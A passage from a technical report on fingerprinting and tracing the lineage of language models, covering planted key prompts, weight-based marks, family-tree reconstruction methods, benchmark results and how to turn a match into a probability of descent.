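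5. Store the list of keys privately, along with the hashes of the released files. Publish a hash of the list, which fixes its contents and date without revealing them.
6. To test a suspect model, send it some of the prompts, count the set responses, and work out how likely that count would be by chance.

The choice in step 1 is a trade-off between random strings and natural sentences. Models memorise random strings easily, and learning them barely disturbs normal behaviour because users don't type them. But an operator can block any input that looks like gibberish. Natural sentences are much harder to filter out, but teaching a model to answer one strangely disturbs its normal behaviour more, and later fine-tuning is more likely to erase the response.

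### The chance calculation

Suppose an unrelated model gives any one set response with probability p, and the tester sends n prompts. If the matches are independent, the probability of exactly k matches is:

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The false-positive rate of a test that requires at least k matches is the sum of these probabilities from k up to n.

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, test a model with ten secret prompts and require at least two to return the planted responses. Before they planted any keys, their four models gave those responses with an average probability below 0.0005, so they cautiously assume a 0.001 chance of a match per prompt. The chance of no matches is then 0.99004 and the chance of exactly one is 0.00991, which leaves about 0.000045, or 1 in 22,000, for two or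 more. At that rate, the test would wrongly flag about 130 of 2.9 million unrelated models. Requiring three matches lowers the rate to about 1 in 8 million.

The same formula gives the chance of catching a real derivative. If the derivative still gives each set response with probability 0.9, it almost always passes the two-match test. If fine-tuning has cut that probability to 0.2, it passes only 62% of the time.

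When a service picks words at random, repeating the questions will eventually draw the set response from a derivative that gives it only occasionally, but also from an unrelated model. With p = 0.001, asking the same ten questions 25 times instead of once raises the chance that an unrelated model gives the set response to at least two of them from 0.0045% to 2.4%. Requiring matches on four different questions lowers it to about 0.007%. The tester should therefore choose the number of rounds and the threshold before starting.

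### Two designs with ten keys

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) set the pattern for later designs. The researchers made ten prompts from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, and paired them all with the same response, the Japanese word for hedgehog. They added 50 ordinary examples and planted the keys in a 13-billion-parameter model in under a minute on one GPU. Because the keys share a response, the matches aren't independent, and a single quirk in a model's behavior could produce all of them.

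The simplest version trained all the weights. Only 32–44% of the keys survived fine-tuning in ten of the eleven models, and benchmark scores fell. A second version presented the prompts as dialogues and trained the model only on the response. All the keys survived in 11 of 12 tests and 75% survived in the other, with no loss of average quality. But some fine-tuned models also answered "hedgehog" to prompts that resembled the keys, in one case 36% of the time, which could help an outsider guess how the fingerprint works. A third version keeps part of the secret in a small private adapter. Its keys survived every test, but the tester needs the suspect model's weights to attach the adapter.

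Chain & Hash, the design by Russinovich and colleagues, also uses ten prompts, but a hash function picks each response from a list of 256, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For question qᵢ, the developer computes:

Hᵢ = SHA-256(qᵢ ‖ Q ‖ R)

Q is the full set of questions, R is the list of responses, and ‖ joins texts end to end. The last byte of Hᵢ, a number from 0 to 255, selects the response. Changing a comma in any question reassigns all ten responses, so a claimant can't simply record a model's existing outputs and call them keys.

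An operator's standing instructions, such as "always answer like a pirate", can distort the responses. Russinovich and colleagues therefore plant the keys with many different instructions and with random tokens around the questions. Planting them took between 8 minutes and 10 hours on eight GPUs, depending on the model. Most benchmark scores changed by less than 2%, and the largest loss was 6.2%, on school mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B's score for following instructions rose by 47%, probably because the training gave it practice. Because planting keys can change a model's behaviour noticeably, safety evaluators should test the version that contains them.

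Russinovich and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama-3 models on general instructions, medical conversations or both. In 39 of 48 combinations of model, question type, fine-tuning data and system prompt, six or fewer rounds of questions were enough for a 99% chance of two matches. The worst case needed 270 rounds. With that many rounds, an unrelated model with p = 0.001 would also have a 72% chance of passing.

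An outside test was much less favourable. Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, planted both kinds of key in four models and fine-tuned each with LoRA on three public datasets. No Chain & Hash key survived in any of the 12 cases. All the hedgehog keys survived in Mistral on two of the datasets, but none survived in LLaMA-2 or LLaMA-3. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method. They also describe their Chain & Hash training data as ten question-and-answer pairs, so they may have left out the padding and varied instructions. If survival depends on such details, a developer should fine-tune copies of the model before release and count how many keys remain.

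Their own method trains the model on 100 ordinary news texts, with no set responses, then checks whether a suspect model assigns those texts unusually high probabilities compared with slightly altered versions. As in the test based on training order, a reference model provides the baseline. With a threshold that misclassified 5% of unseen texts, the test usually recognised more than 70% of the planted texts after fine-tuning, but in some cases fewer than 20%. The test requires the suspect's token probabilities.

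### Thousands of keys

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 keys in Llama-3.1-8B without a large loss of quality. Their prompts are ordinary English, and the set responses are sensible but uncommon continuations. The method, called Perinucleus sampling, works as follows:

1. Ask the model for its probabilities for the next token after the prompt.
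2. Starting with the likeliest token, add up the probabilities until they reach 80%, and set those tokens aside.
3. Pick one of the next three tokens at random and make it the response.

Suppose a prompt ends "it's often overlooked until the", and the model gives "end" 50%, "last" 20% and "very" 12%. These total 82%, so the response comes from the next three candidates, perhaps "final", "project" and "deadline". Fine-tuning the model to prefer "final" changes it much less than teaching it to answer with a random word.

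The random pick also limits false positives. Whatever an unrelated model answers, it has at most a one in three chance of naming the secret choice, even if it predicts text almost exactly as the base model does. For M keys, m matches and a choice among w tokens, Nasery and colleagues derive:

false-positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M) · (m − M/w)²)

If 60 of 100 keys match and w = 3, the bound on the false-positive rate is about 7 in 10 million. It doesn't require control models, but it holds only if the picks were random and stayed secret. The real rate is usually far lower, because most of the unrelated models checked gave the set responses a probability well below 0.1.

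After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions, 77% of keys survived when 1,024 were planted, and over 60% when 8,192 were planted. Letting the model change more during planting raised survival for 1,024 keys to 97%, but the average benchmark score was 58.0 instead of 61.1. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems erased fewer keys than fine-tuning on Alpaca, probably because mathematics prompts look less like the keys. Averaging the keyed model's weights equally with those of an instruction-tuned version left 61% of the keys intact.

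Adding a standing instruction also cut this design's detection rate from 99% to 55%, but planting the keys with varied instructions restored it. When Russinovich and colleagues tried the published code, pirate-style instructions reduced detection to below 10%. A setting that formats the keys as chat messages raised it to about 90%, but the model then followed its operator's instructions less reliably.

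### Marks added by each modifier

Keys in the base model don't identify the people who modified it later. With the adapter version of Instructional Fingerprinting, three successive owners could each plant their own keys in LLaMA2-7B, and all three sets still worked after further fine-tuning. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) presents a method designed specifically for such chains. Each modifier writes a 32-bit mark into the weights, so reading it requires access to the weights instead of a prompt.

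The modifier's private key determines which group of weights stores each bit and assigns each weight a plus or minus sign. The software multiplies each weight by its assigned sign and adds the results. A positive total encodes 1 and a negative total encodes 0. If three weights are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, with signs +, + and −, the total is 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, which encodes 0. To store a 1 with a safety margin of 0.5, the modifier has to raise the total by 0.7, which means moving each weight by about 0.23 in the direction of its sign. Real groups contain far more weights, so each one moves much less. The software repeats each bit in several matrices and takes a weighted vote among the copies when reading the mark. Anyone with the key can read the mark without the original model.

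Zhang and colleagues marked a base model, then fine-tuned it three times, adding another mark after each round. All four marks remained fully readable in models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The smallest model's average score on three benchmarks fell from 47.5% to 47.3%. In a separate test, 12 marks coexisted without errors. Fine-tuning at about 20 times the normal learning rate damaged roughly 9% of a mark's bits.

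The chance formula applies here too, with p = 1/2, because reading with a wrong key gives essentially random bits. A test that requires at least 24 of 32 bits to be correct has a false-positive rate of 0.35%, consistent with the experiment, where 1 of 200 attempts with wrong keys passed. Requiring 29 bits would lower the rate to about 1 in 800,000 and still accept all four marks after 4-bit quantisation, the harsher of the two settings tested.

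The marks show who contributed to a model but not in what order. They also depend on contributors choosing to add them, and someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals has little reason to do so.

| Design | What the developer plants | Effect on quality | Survival after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting, dialogue version | 10 keys with one shared response | No average loss | 75–100% of keys in the designers' tests, 0–100% in the outside test |
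| Chain & Hash | 10 keys, responses chosen by a hash | Mostly under 2%, worst loss 6.2% | Usually two matches within six rounds, but no keys in the outside test |
| Perinucleus | Up to 24,576 keys | About 5% lower on three further models | 77% of 1,024 keys, over 60% of 8,192 |
| LineageMark | A 32-bit mark per modifier | 0.2 points lower on average | All bits after three rounds, on small models only |

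### Why a key is spent after one public use

To test a hosted model, the developer must send the secret prompt to its operator, who can record it and block it in future. If the developer publishes the prompt as evidence, every other operator can also block it, or fine-tune the response away. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that each key can be used in only one test. A developer with 8,192 keys who sends 100 at a time can run 81 tests. A developer using Chain & Hash has to reveal all ten questions to prove even two matches, because every response depends on the whole set. Each set therefore supports only one public claim.

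With a large supply of keys, the developer can also put different ones in each copy of the weights. A match then shows which licensee's copy a derivative came from, and the developer could distinguish successive versions of a model in the same way. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a way to generate the weight changes for a new key from a written description, so each copy doesn't need a separate training run.

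Other recent designs avoid fixed prompts. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to slightly favour certain words whenever it answers on a chosen subject or in a chosen language. If the language is French, any French question can serve as a test. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) encodes an identity in answers to ordinary questions and uses error correction to recover bits that later modifications flip. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) hides the signal in how answers are organised. These tests are harder to recognise than fixed prompts, but an operator who sees enough of them may work out the pattern, a problem that *The Shape of Ownership* leaves open.

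### Showing a match to a third party

A prompt and a matching response prove little by themselves. The claimant may have found an odd answer by querying the suspect model, or planted the key in a copy afterwards. The published hash from step 5 addresses the first possibility, because a court can check that the list of keys matches a hash published before the suspect model existed. The court can then send the prompts itself.

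Chain & Hash is meant to work without a trusted authority. Matching all ten responses by luck would take about 256¹⁰ attempts, which is infeasible, but the usual rule requires only two matches and is much weaker against a deliberate forger. Suppose the forger finds ten questions that a model already answers with phrases from the list. Reordering the list reassigns every response, and about one order in 1,500 produces two matches, so a computer can find one almost instantly. Publishing a hash in advance or requiring many more matches prevents this forgery.

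For Perinucleus keys, Nasery and colleagues suggest calculating each response from the prompt and a private code instead of picking it at random. The developer can later reveal the code to show that the responses weren't chosen to fit the suspect model. *iSeal* (2025) keeps part of the secret in a separate encoder, so someone with only the model's weights can't reconstruct the secret.

The developer can also register the keys with a trusted third party, which runs the test and announces only the result. Instructional Fingerprinting proposes this but acknowledges that setting up a fair and transparent registry may be harder than running the test. The suspect model's operator still receives the prompts, so this hides them only from the public.

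*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes ZKROWNN, a system in which an owner uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a secret trigger produces the owner's signature in a given model. Anyone can check the short proof without learning the trigger. The owner needs the suspect model's weights to build the proof, and doing so for large language models remains a research problem.

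If a developer fine-tunes another's model and adds its own keys, both parties' keys may work on the modified model. Russinovich and colleagues settle the resulting ownership dispute by checking the keys on the earliest public release, where only the original developer's keys work. This requires an intact copy of that release with an undisputed date.

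## Finding the direction and the path of descent

Most tests for descent give the same score if the tester swaps the two models. A similarity of 0.99 between A and B therefore fits equally well whether B came from A, A came from B, or both came from a third model, C. Anyone making a safety argument needs to know which of these happened and how the weights were changed along the way.

Suppose evaluators tested a chat model, T, and found that it refuses to help people make weapons. A company deploys a close relative, D, and cites those tests. Any of these could be true:

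- The company made D by fine-tuning T. The tests are relevant, although the fine-tuning may have weakened the refusals.
- T's developer made T by fine-tuning D. D is then the raw model from before the refusal training, and it never had the safeguard.
- Both models came from C, and only T received refusal training.
- The company made D from a version of T that somebody had stripped of its refusals. T is an ancestor of D, but the tests no longer apply.

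The weights of T and D could be nearly identical in all four cases.

Some evidence does show which of two models descends from the other. Anyone can round a model's weights to get a quantised copy, but the copy doesn't hold enough information to rebuild the original. The training-order test also shows direction. A model that existed before a developer shuffled the training data can't reflect that shuffle, so a suspect model that matches the order must have come from that run or descended from a model that did, unless the developer reused the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that the test applies to any phase of training with shuffled data. In principle, a record of each fine-tuning run could therefore confirm one link in the chain, though a short run supplies far fewer examples than initial training does.

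Upload dates also help. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) uses them, along with other patterns, to draw links between public models. Upload dates are weak evidence if a developer wants to mislead, because the developer can publish an old model late.

### MoTHer: a family tree from weights

*Neural Lineage* (2024) set the task of picking a model's parent from a list of candidates. Whoever writes such a list has already decided the direction. MoTHer, the method in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, instead takes a set of models and works out both the links and their direction. It begins with the distance between each pair of models u and v, averaged over their L layers:

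ℓ(u, v) = (1/L) Σ ‖u_ℓ − v_ℓ‖

The distances between models' weights alone don't establish the order of descent. Separate fine-tuning runs usually move the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. If two successive runs each move them by 2, the first and last models are about √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 apart, as are two siblings that each moved 2 from a shared parent. The distances are enough to identify the model in the middle, but not to determine whether it is the parent of the other two or the second of three generations.

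To orient the links, MoTHer uses kurtosis, which measures how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values:

k(u) = Σ E[(u_ℓ − μ)⁴] / (E[(u_ℓ − μ)²])²

Here μ is the average weight in a layer, E means the average over that layer's weights, and the sum runs over layers. The weights −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 have a kurtosis of 1, while −3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 have a kurtosis of 3. In the researchers' experiments, kurtosis rose during general pretraining and fell during fine-tuning on a narrower task. Variance, skewness and entropy changed less consistently. The root of a family of fine-tunes should therefore have the highest kurtosis. The rule reverses for continued pretraining, so MoTHer's user has to specify which kind of training produced each model.

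Take three fine-tuning generations, A, B and C, with kurtosis 9, 8 and 7. A and B are 2 apart, B and C are 2 apart, and A and C are 2.8 apart. Each arrow costs its distance, plus a penalty if it points from lower kurtosis to higher. MoTHer sets the penalty at 0.3 times the average distance, here about 0.7. The possible trees include:

- A → B → C, which costs 2 + 2 = 4.0
- B → A and B → C, which cost 2.7 + 2 = 4.7
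- A → B and A → C, which cost 2 + 2.8 = 4.8
- C → B → A, which costs 2.7 + 2.7 = 5.4

The directed tree with the lowest total edge weight is the true one. For larger sets of models, the standard Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm finds it without listing every possible tree. MoTHer first sorts unrelated models into separate families by distance, since the algorithm would otherwise join them into one false tree.

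For LoRA adapters, MoTHer replaces distance with the rank of the difference between two weight matrices, roughly the number of independent directions in which they differ. One rank-16 adapter changes a matrix by at most rank 16, and two in succession by at most 32. This is also useful for finding hidden steps. If a company declares one rank-16 adapter but the difference from the tested checkpoint has rank 32, somebody made another change. (Quantisation adds small differences in every direction, so the check works best on full-precision weights.)

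The researchers tested MoTHer on more than 500 image models, counting a link as correct only if its direction was right. MoTHer recovered every link among adapters of varied rank and 94% of links among fully fine-tuned models. On a tree of 121 models five levels deep, accuracy was 79%. On five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it got three of the four links right but made version 1.4 a child of version 1.3, when the two are siblings. A safety argument that relied on this result would wrongly treat tests of version 1.3 as tests of version 1.4's ancestor.

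These results don't show that kurtosis finds the direction of descent between language models equally well. There is better evidence for finding the links themselves. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* built trees of language models from weight distances alone and found every true link, without its direction, in all 25 test trees. Every model in each family was available for these tests.

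### TRACE-Edge: tracing earlier training through likelihoods

The same paper's own method, TRACE-Edge, doesn't use weights. It needs the probability that each model gives to text the tester supplies, which some services return. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and a model fine-tuned from the result inherits much of the increase. The tester gathers examples from every task used for fine-tuning in the family, such as maths problems or translations. For a question x and an answer y of |y| tokens, model m's average log-likelihood is:

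S_m(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σ log p_m(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The deviation of m from another model f on task τ is the average difference over the set of examples P_τ:

δ_τ(f → m) = (1/|P_τ|) Σ [S_m(x, y) − S_f(x, y)]

Swapping the two models reverses the sign. If f is the parent of m, the deviation should be clearly positive for the one task that m learned and close to zero for the rest. If f is a grandparent, two tasks should be positive. If f is a descendant or a sibling, at least one should be negative. The score rewards the pattern for a parent:

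s(f → m) = δ₍₁₎ − max(δ₍₂₎, |δ_min|)

Here δ₍₁₎ and δ₍₂₎ are the largest and second-largest deviations, and δ_min is the lowest.

In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes a root model R on maths to make M, then fine-tunes M on translation to make N. The average log-likelihoods, where closer to zero is better, are:

| Model | Maths examples | Translation examples |
|---|---|---|
| R | −1.0 | −2.0 |
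| M | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| N | −0.5 | −1.2 |

These give the following deviations and scores:

| Possible link | Maths | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R → M | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| R → N | +0.5 | +0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| M → N | −0.1 | +0.8 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
| N → M | +0.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 |

TRACE-Edge picks the tree with the highest total score. The true chain, R → M → N, scores 1.3. The tree in which M and N are both children of R scores 0.9, and R → N → M scores −0.4.

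The method fails if the translation training erases the effect of the maths training. Suppose N's maths figure falls back to −1.0. The score for R → N then rises to 0.8 and the score for M → N drops to 0.2, so TRACE-Edge makes N a direct child of R and misses the intermediate step through M.

The researchers built trees of seven or nine models from Llama and Qwen roots with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Given the actual training examples, TRACE-Edge identified the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing in a seven-model tree. Labeling every model a child of the root would be correct 32% of the time. TRACE-Set, a simpler variant, compares the lists of tasks that each model seems to have learned, and it reached 84%.

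A tester who lacks the training examples can use similar ones from the same source, but TRACE-Edge's accuracy then drops to 56%. A tree built from how often models agree on the next word, with the root given, scored 51% with the similar examples. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama trees, TRACE-Edge scored 23%, worse than labeling every model a child of the root.

TRACE-Edge also assumes that the tester knows the root, has every model in the family, and has a list that covers every fine-tuning task. The researchers relax only the first requirement, by guessing the root from how evenly a model performs across tasks. Using the training examples, they guessed correctly for 22 of 25 trees. The other two requirements are not met whenever somebody hides a modification. If the refusal-removal step is missing from the list and nobody published the resulting model, the method has no examples for detecting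 the step and cannot place it in the tree.

### Checking a claimed parent by what the child kept and lost

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, check one claimed pair at a time instead of building a tree. They reason that what the parent knew should equal what the child kept plus what fine-tuning changed or removed. To represent the second part, they construct an extra model from three sets of weights:

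θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the claimed parent and child, and θ₀ is the starting point of the parent's own training. They give the same prompts to all three models and turn the responses into lists of numbers, h_P, h_C and h_Δ. A small network Φ, trained on known pairs, combines the child's list with the extra model's, and the score is the cosine similarity between the result and the parent's list:

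score = cos(h_P, Φ(h_C, h_Δ))

Among image classifiers, scores clustered around 0.83–0.88 for parents, 0.54–0.57 for grandparents, 0.39–0.45 for great-grandparents and below 0.20 for unrelated models. The method could therefore estimate how many generations separate a deployed model from the one evaluators tested. On the Llama-3.1-8B family, it detected 97% of related pairs, with a false-positive rate of 2%.

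For language models, though, Shang and colleagues used siblings in place of grandparents, because both are two fine-tuning steps away. A safety argument has to distinguish the two, since only a grandparent is an ancestor. The formula changes when parent and child swap places, but the false claims in the experiments involved other relatives and unrelated models, so it is unknown how reliably the score would detect a claim that reverses parent and child.

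### PhyloLM's trees without arrows

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrow a method that biologists use to compare populations by their genes. They give each model the beginnings of 128 texts, sample 32 continuations of each, and record the first four characters. If P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each continuation for two models, the similarity, summed over all texts and continuations, is:

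S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² · Σ P₂²)

If, for a single text, one model writes "like" half the time and "love" the other half, and another always writes "like", then S is 0.5/√0.5 ≈ 0.71 and the distance, −log S, is about 0.35. The neighbour-joining algorithm then builds a tree whose branch lengths approximate the distances.

In biology, common ancestors are usually extinct, so every living population sits at the tip of a branch. PhyloLM also places every language model at a tip, even when the set includes an ancestor. Mistral 7B appears at a tip beside its descendants, and nothing in the tree marks it as their parent. On five Mistral derivatives with no ancestors among them, the method recovered the true branching from maths texts. It also recovered the branching from computer code but put the root in the wrong place, so the researchers prefer to draw trees without roots.

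As with other output tests, shared training text can make separately trained models look related in PhyloLM's results. For example, some OPT, Pythia and Falcon models ended up close together despite being trained separately. The method can narrow a search for relatives among closed models (it covered 45 of them), but the tester needs other evidence to show which model descends from which.

### What merging does to a family tree

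MoTHer, TRACE-Edge and PhyloLM all build trees with one parent per model, so they cannot represent merged models, which have several. Horwitz and colleagues propose a graph that allows multiple parents, but they describe recovering those links as largely unexplored. By their count, merging is about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models.

The error can spread to the models around a merge. Suppose two fine-tunes, B and C, are each at distance 1 from their base A, in unrelated directions, and someone averages them to make M. M is then about 0.71 from each of A, B and C. The shortest links all connect to M, so a tree based on distance puts M in the centre and can make B and C its children. MoTHer's penalty for wrong directions isn't large enough to rule this out.

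TRACE-Edge might confuse a merged model with one that learned two tasks in succession. A blend of a maths model and a translation model, for example, may predict both kinds of text better than the root does, much as a model trained on one task and then the other would. Shang and colleagues' method could check each claimed parent separately, but their paper doesn't report separate results for merges.

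In a small experiment with image models, MoTHer identified both parents of every merge, but the parents came from unrelated base models, which made them easy to distinguish. People who merge language models usually combine fine-tunes of one base, which are harder to tell apart because their weights are almost parallel. Bin Adil and Aamir subtract the base from the merged model and from each candidate parent, then find the proportions in which the parents' differences best match the merged model's.

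If two fine-tunes changed a pair of weights by (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the merged model differs from the base by (1, 0.3), then the merge is 0.5 of the first fine-tune, 0.3 of the second and 0.2 of the base. Monarch-7B's author published a recipe of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 from samples of the weights.

Even so, their software labelled that result ambiguous. It classifies a model as a merge only if a mixture explains it much better than any single candidate does, because adding an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little. Monarch-7B fell below the threshold, partly because the merging method had randomly dropped some of the parents' changes.

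The method also needs the actual parents on its list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and when that parent was listed, the method gave it a proportion of 1.000. When only more distant ancestors were listed, it gave one grandparent 0.44, which could be mistaken for a merge proportion. A safety argument about a merged model has to cover every parent, including those with small shares, because merging a tested chat model with an unknown fine-tune gives the result an untested ancestor.

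## How often the tests are right, and how to combine them

Most of the detection rates in the earlier sections come from the methods' own designers, who also chose the test models. Comparing the methods fairly requires running them all on the same models, as Shao and colleagues did in 2025 with a benchmark called LeaFBench.

### Eight methods on the same models

LeaFBench covers seven model families: Qwen2.5 at 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B v0.3, Gemma-2-2B and TinyLlama-1.1B. Shao and colleagues collected fine-tunes, adapters, quantised copies, merges and distilled models of each from Hugging Face, for a total of 65 checkpoints including the originals. They then ran each of the seven instruction-tuned models under 12 other settings, such as a role-play instruction or more random word choice, which added 84 instances. The 149 instances fall into 13 categories,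 one of which is the pretrained models.

The 13 candidate parents are the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of each model family, except for TinyLlama, which has only a chat version. Pairing each parent with all 149 instances gives 1,937 pairs. Roughly 1,650 of these join models from different families, so a method with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly match about 16 of them.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Derivatives detected at 1% false positives |
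|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter distribution (Yoon and colleagues) | Spread of attention weights, layer by layer | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | The corrections that training would make to the weights | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| TRAP | Answers to prompts optimised for the parent | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| MET | Distribution of answers | 0.654 | 35.6% |
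| LLMmap | Answers, as scored by a trained classifier | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| SEF | Average meaning of answers | 0.581 | 28.2% |

The first four methods need the suspect's weights, and the last four need only its answers. The two that compare weights directly are close to perfect, while the best query-only method misses nearly two thirds of the derivatives. On a subset of four models, TRAP took about three hours, while the two best methods each took under a minute.

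### Losses after each kind of modification

The overall figures flatter some of the query-only methods. In 84 of the 149 instances, the weights are exactly those of an instruction-tuned model in the list and only the settings differ. A test that recognises an unchanged model can therefore do fairly well without recognising a single fine-tune. These are the AUCs for the instances whose weights somebody did change:

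| Method | Instruction tuning | Other fine-tuning | Adapters | Quantisation | Merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter distribution | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HuRef | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| REEF | 0.991 | 0.843 | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.936 | 0.843 |
| TRAP | 0.757 | 0.619 | 0.661 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.567 |
| MET | 0.725 | 0.505 | 0.509 | 0.589 | 0.568 | 0.561 |

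MET scores 0.505 on fine-tuned models, which is no better than guessing. This isn't surprising, because it was built to check whether a service runs exactly the model it advertises.

The perfect scores for distillation come from how LeaFBench assigns parents. It classifies DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as a derivative of Qwen2.5-14B, whose weights it started from, rather than of R1, which generated its training answers. The benchmark therefore can't show whether any method would detect a teacher model such as R1.

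Merges that take little from a parent are harder to trace to it. *SELF* (2025) introduces another weight-based method, which detected 97.9% of the derivatives among LeaFBench's 65 checkpoints at a 1% false positive rate. Its main failure was dot-v2.7, a merge that contains very little of TinyLlama. REEF and a variant of HuRef also missed that merge.

LeaFBench also contains models whose makers removed the refusals, such as an "abliterated" version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two best weight methods both ranked every Llama-3.1 derivative, including this one, above every unrelated model. These rankings are correct about descent, but anyone who took them as evidence that a model kept its safeguards would be badly misled.

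### How far the benchmark generalises

The models are small (1.1 to 14 billion parameters) and old (the base models date from 2023 or 2024) by the standards of late 2026, and none is a mixture-of-experts model. The roughly 1,650 unrelated comparisons are also weaker evidence about false positives than their number suggests, because they repeat the only 21 pairs that seven families can form, with different fine-tunes and settings. LeaFBench also can't show whether the method confuses particular families that the benchmark doesn't include.

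The parameter-distribution method, which was behind the accusation against Huawei's Pangu, may have this problem. *Who Built This Model?* tested it on pairs of models that one company had trained separately at different sizes, such as two sizes of Qwen, and on pairs from unrelated developers. The scores for the two kinds of pair overlapped substantially around 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither kind counts as descent under Cisco's definition, so high scores among them are a likely source of false matches. The method did separate the only pair of sizes from the same series in LeaFBench, Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, but one pair is weak evidence.

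### Why newer results disagree

Query-only methods have improved since 2025. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes ZeroPrint, which measures how a model's answers shift when the wording of a prompt changes. The paper reports an AUC of 0.72 on LeaFBench and detection of 37% of derivatives at a 1% false positive rate. *SetPrint* repeated the test and found that ZeroPrint detected 32%. SetPrint's own method, which uses 200 responses from each model, reached an AUC of 0.776 and detected 40.3%. That is the best query-only result on LeaFBench so far among methods that need no training, but it still misses about three in five derivatives.

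Other benchmarks give much higher scores. Stemma's 0.967 and 87.8% come from a set of 56 checkpoints that Zhang and colleagues assembled themselves. Hu and colleagues had reported that LLMPrint caught more than 81% of the derivatives of every base model they tried, with fewer than 1.5% false positives, but on Zhang's set it had an AUC of 0.516, barely better than chance. Nikolić and colleagues' agreement test, which had done well on their own benchmarks, scored 0.556 on Zhang's set.

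Much of this gap comes from prompt formatting. Pretrained models expect plain text, while chat models expect each message inside a template of special markers. Zhang and colleagues queried each model in its recommended format, so they often compared a parent's continuation of plain text with a derivative's reply to a chat message. When they sent plain text to every model, the agreement test's AUC rose from 0.556 to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. With false positives limited to 1%, Stemma still did better, detecting 89.8% of derivatives compared with 81.6% for the best competing test.

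The same mismatch may explain why TRAP's AUC in LeaFBench was between 0.50 and 0.71 when the candidate parent was a pretrained model, but between 0.78 and 0.89 when it was instruction-tuned. Shao and colleagues suggest instead that instruction-tuned models answer more predictably. Both explanations could be true. A tester who can't switch off a commercial service's chat format should, where possible, compare the service with an instruction-tuned version of the candidate parent.

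Zhang and colleagues also count two models as related if they belong to the same family, whichever came first. A test therefore scores a success when it matches an instruction-tuned source with the pretrained model it came from, even though the pretrained model does not descend from the source. Stemma's 87.8% is its rate for detecting that two models belong to the same family, and its rate for detecting descent from a particular checkpoint could be quite different.

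Cisco tested its toolkit on a different benchmark, with 55 related and 56 unrelated model pairs, according to *Model Provenance Kit*. Help Net Security reports 98.1% precision and 94.6% recall, which means that the toolkit missed three related pairs and falsely matched one unrelated pair. The false-match rate was therefore 1.8%, but with only 56 unrelated pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to nearly 10%.

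### From a match to a probability

After a match, the chance that the suspect is a derivative depends on the test's error rates and on the prior probability, which is how likely descent seemed before the test.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspects are derivatives, so the prior is 10%. At the 1% threshold, the parameter-distribution method matches 99 of the derivatives and 9 of the 900 unrelated models, so 92% of its 108 matches are correct. TRAP also matches 9 unrelated models but only 23 derivatives, so 72% of its matches are correct. The 968 suspects that TRAP doesn't match include 77 derivatives, so a negative result from TRAP lowers the probability that a suspect is a derivative only from 10% to 8%.

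The general rule is easiest to write with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. After a match:

new odds = prior odds × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

A non-match multiplies the odds by (1 − true-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate). For the parameter-distribution method, a match multiplies the odds by about 99. For TRAP, a match multiplies them by 23 and a non-match by 0.78.

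| Prior probability | Parameter distribution: match | Parameter distribution: no match | TRAP: match | TRAP: no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | under 0.01% | 2% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 92% | 0.1% | 72% | 8% |
| 50% | 99% | 0.8% | 96% | 44% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 7% | 99.5% | 88% |

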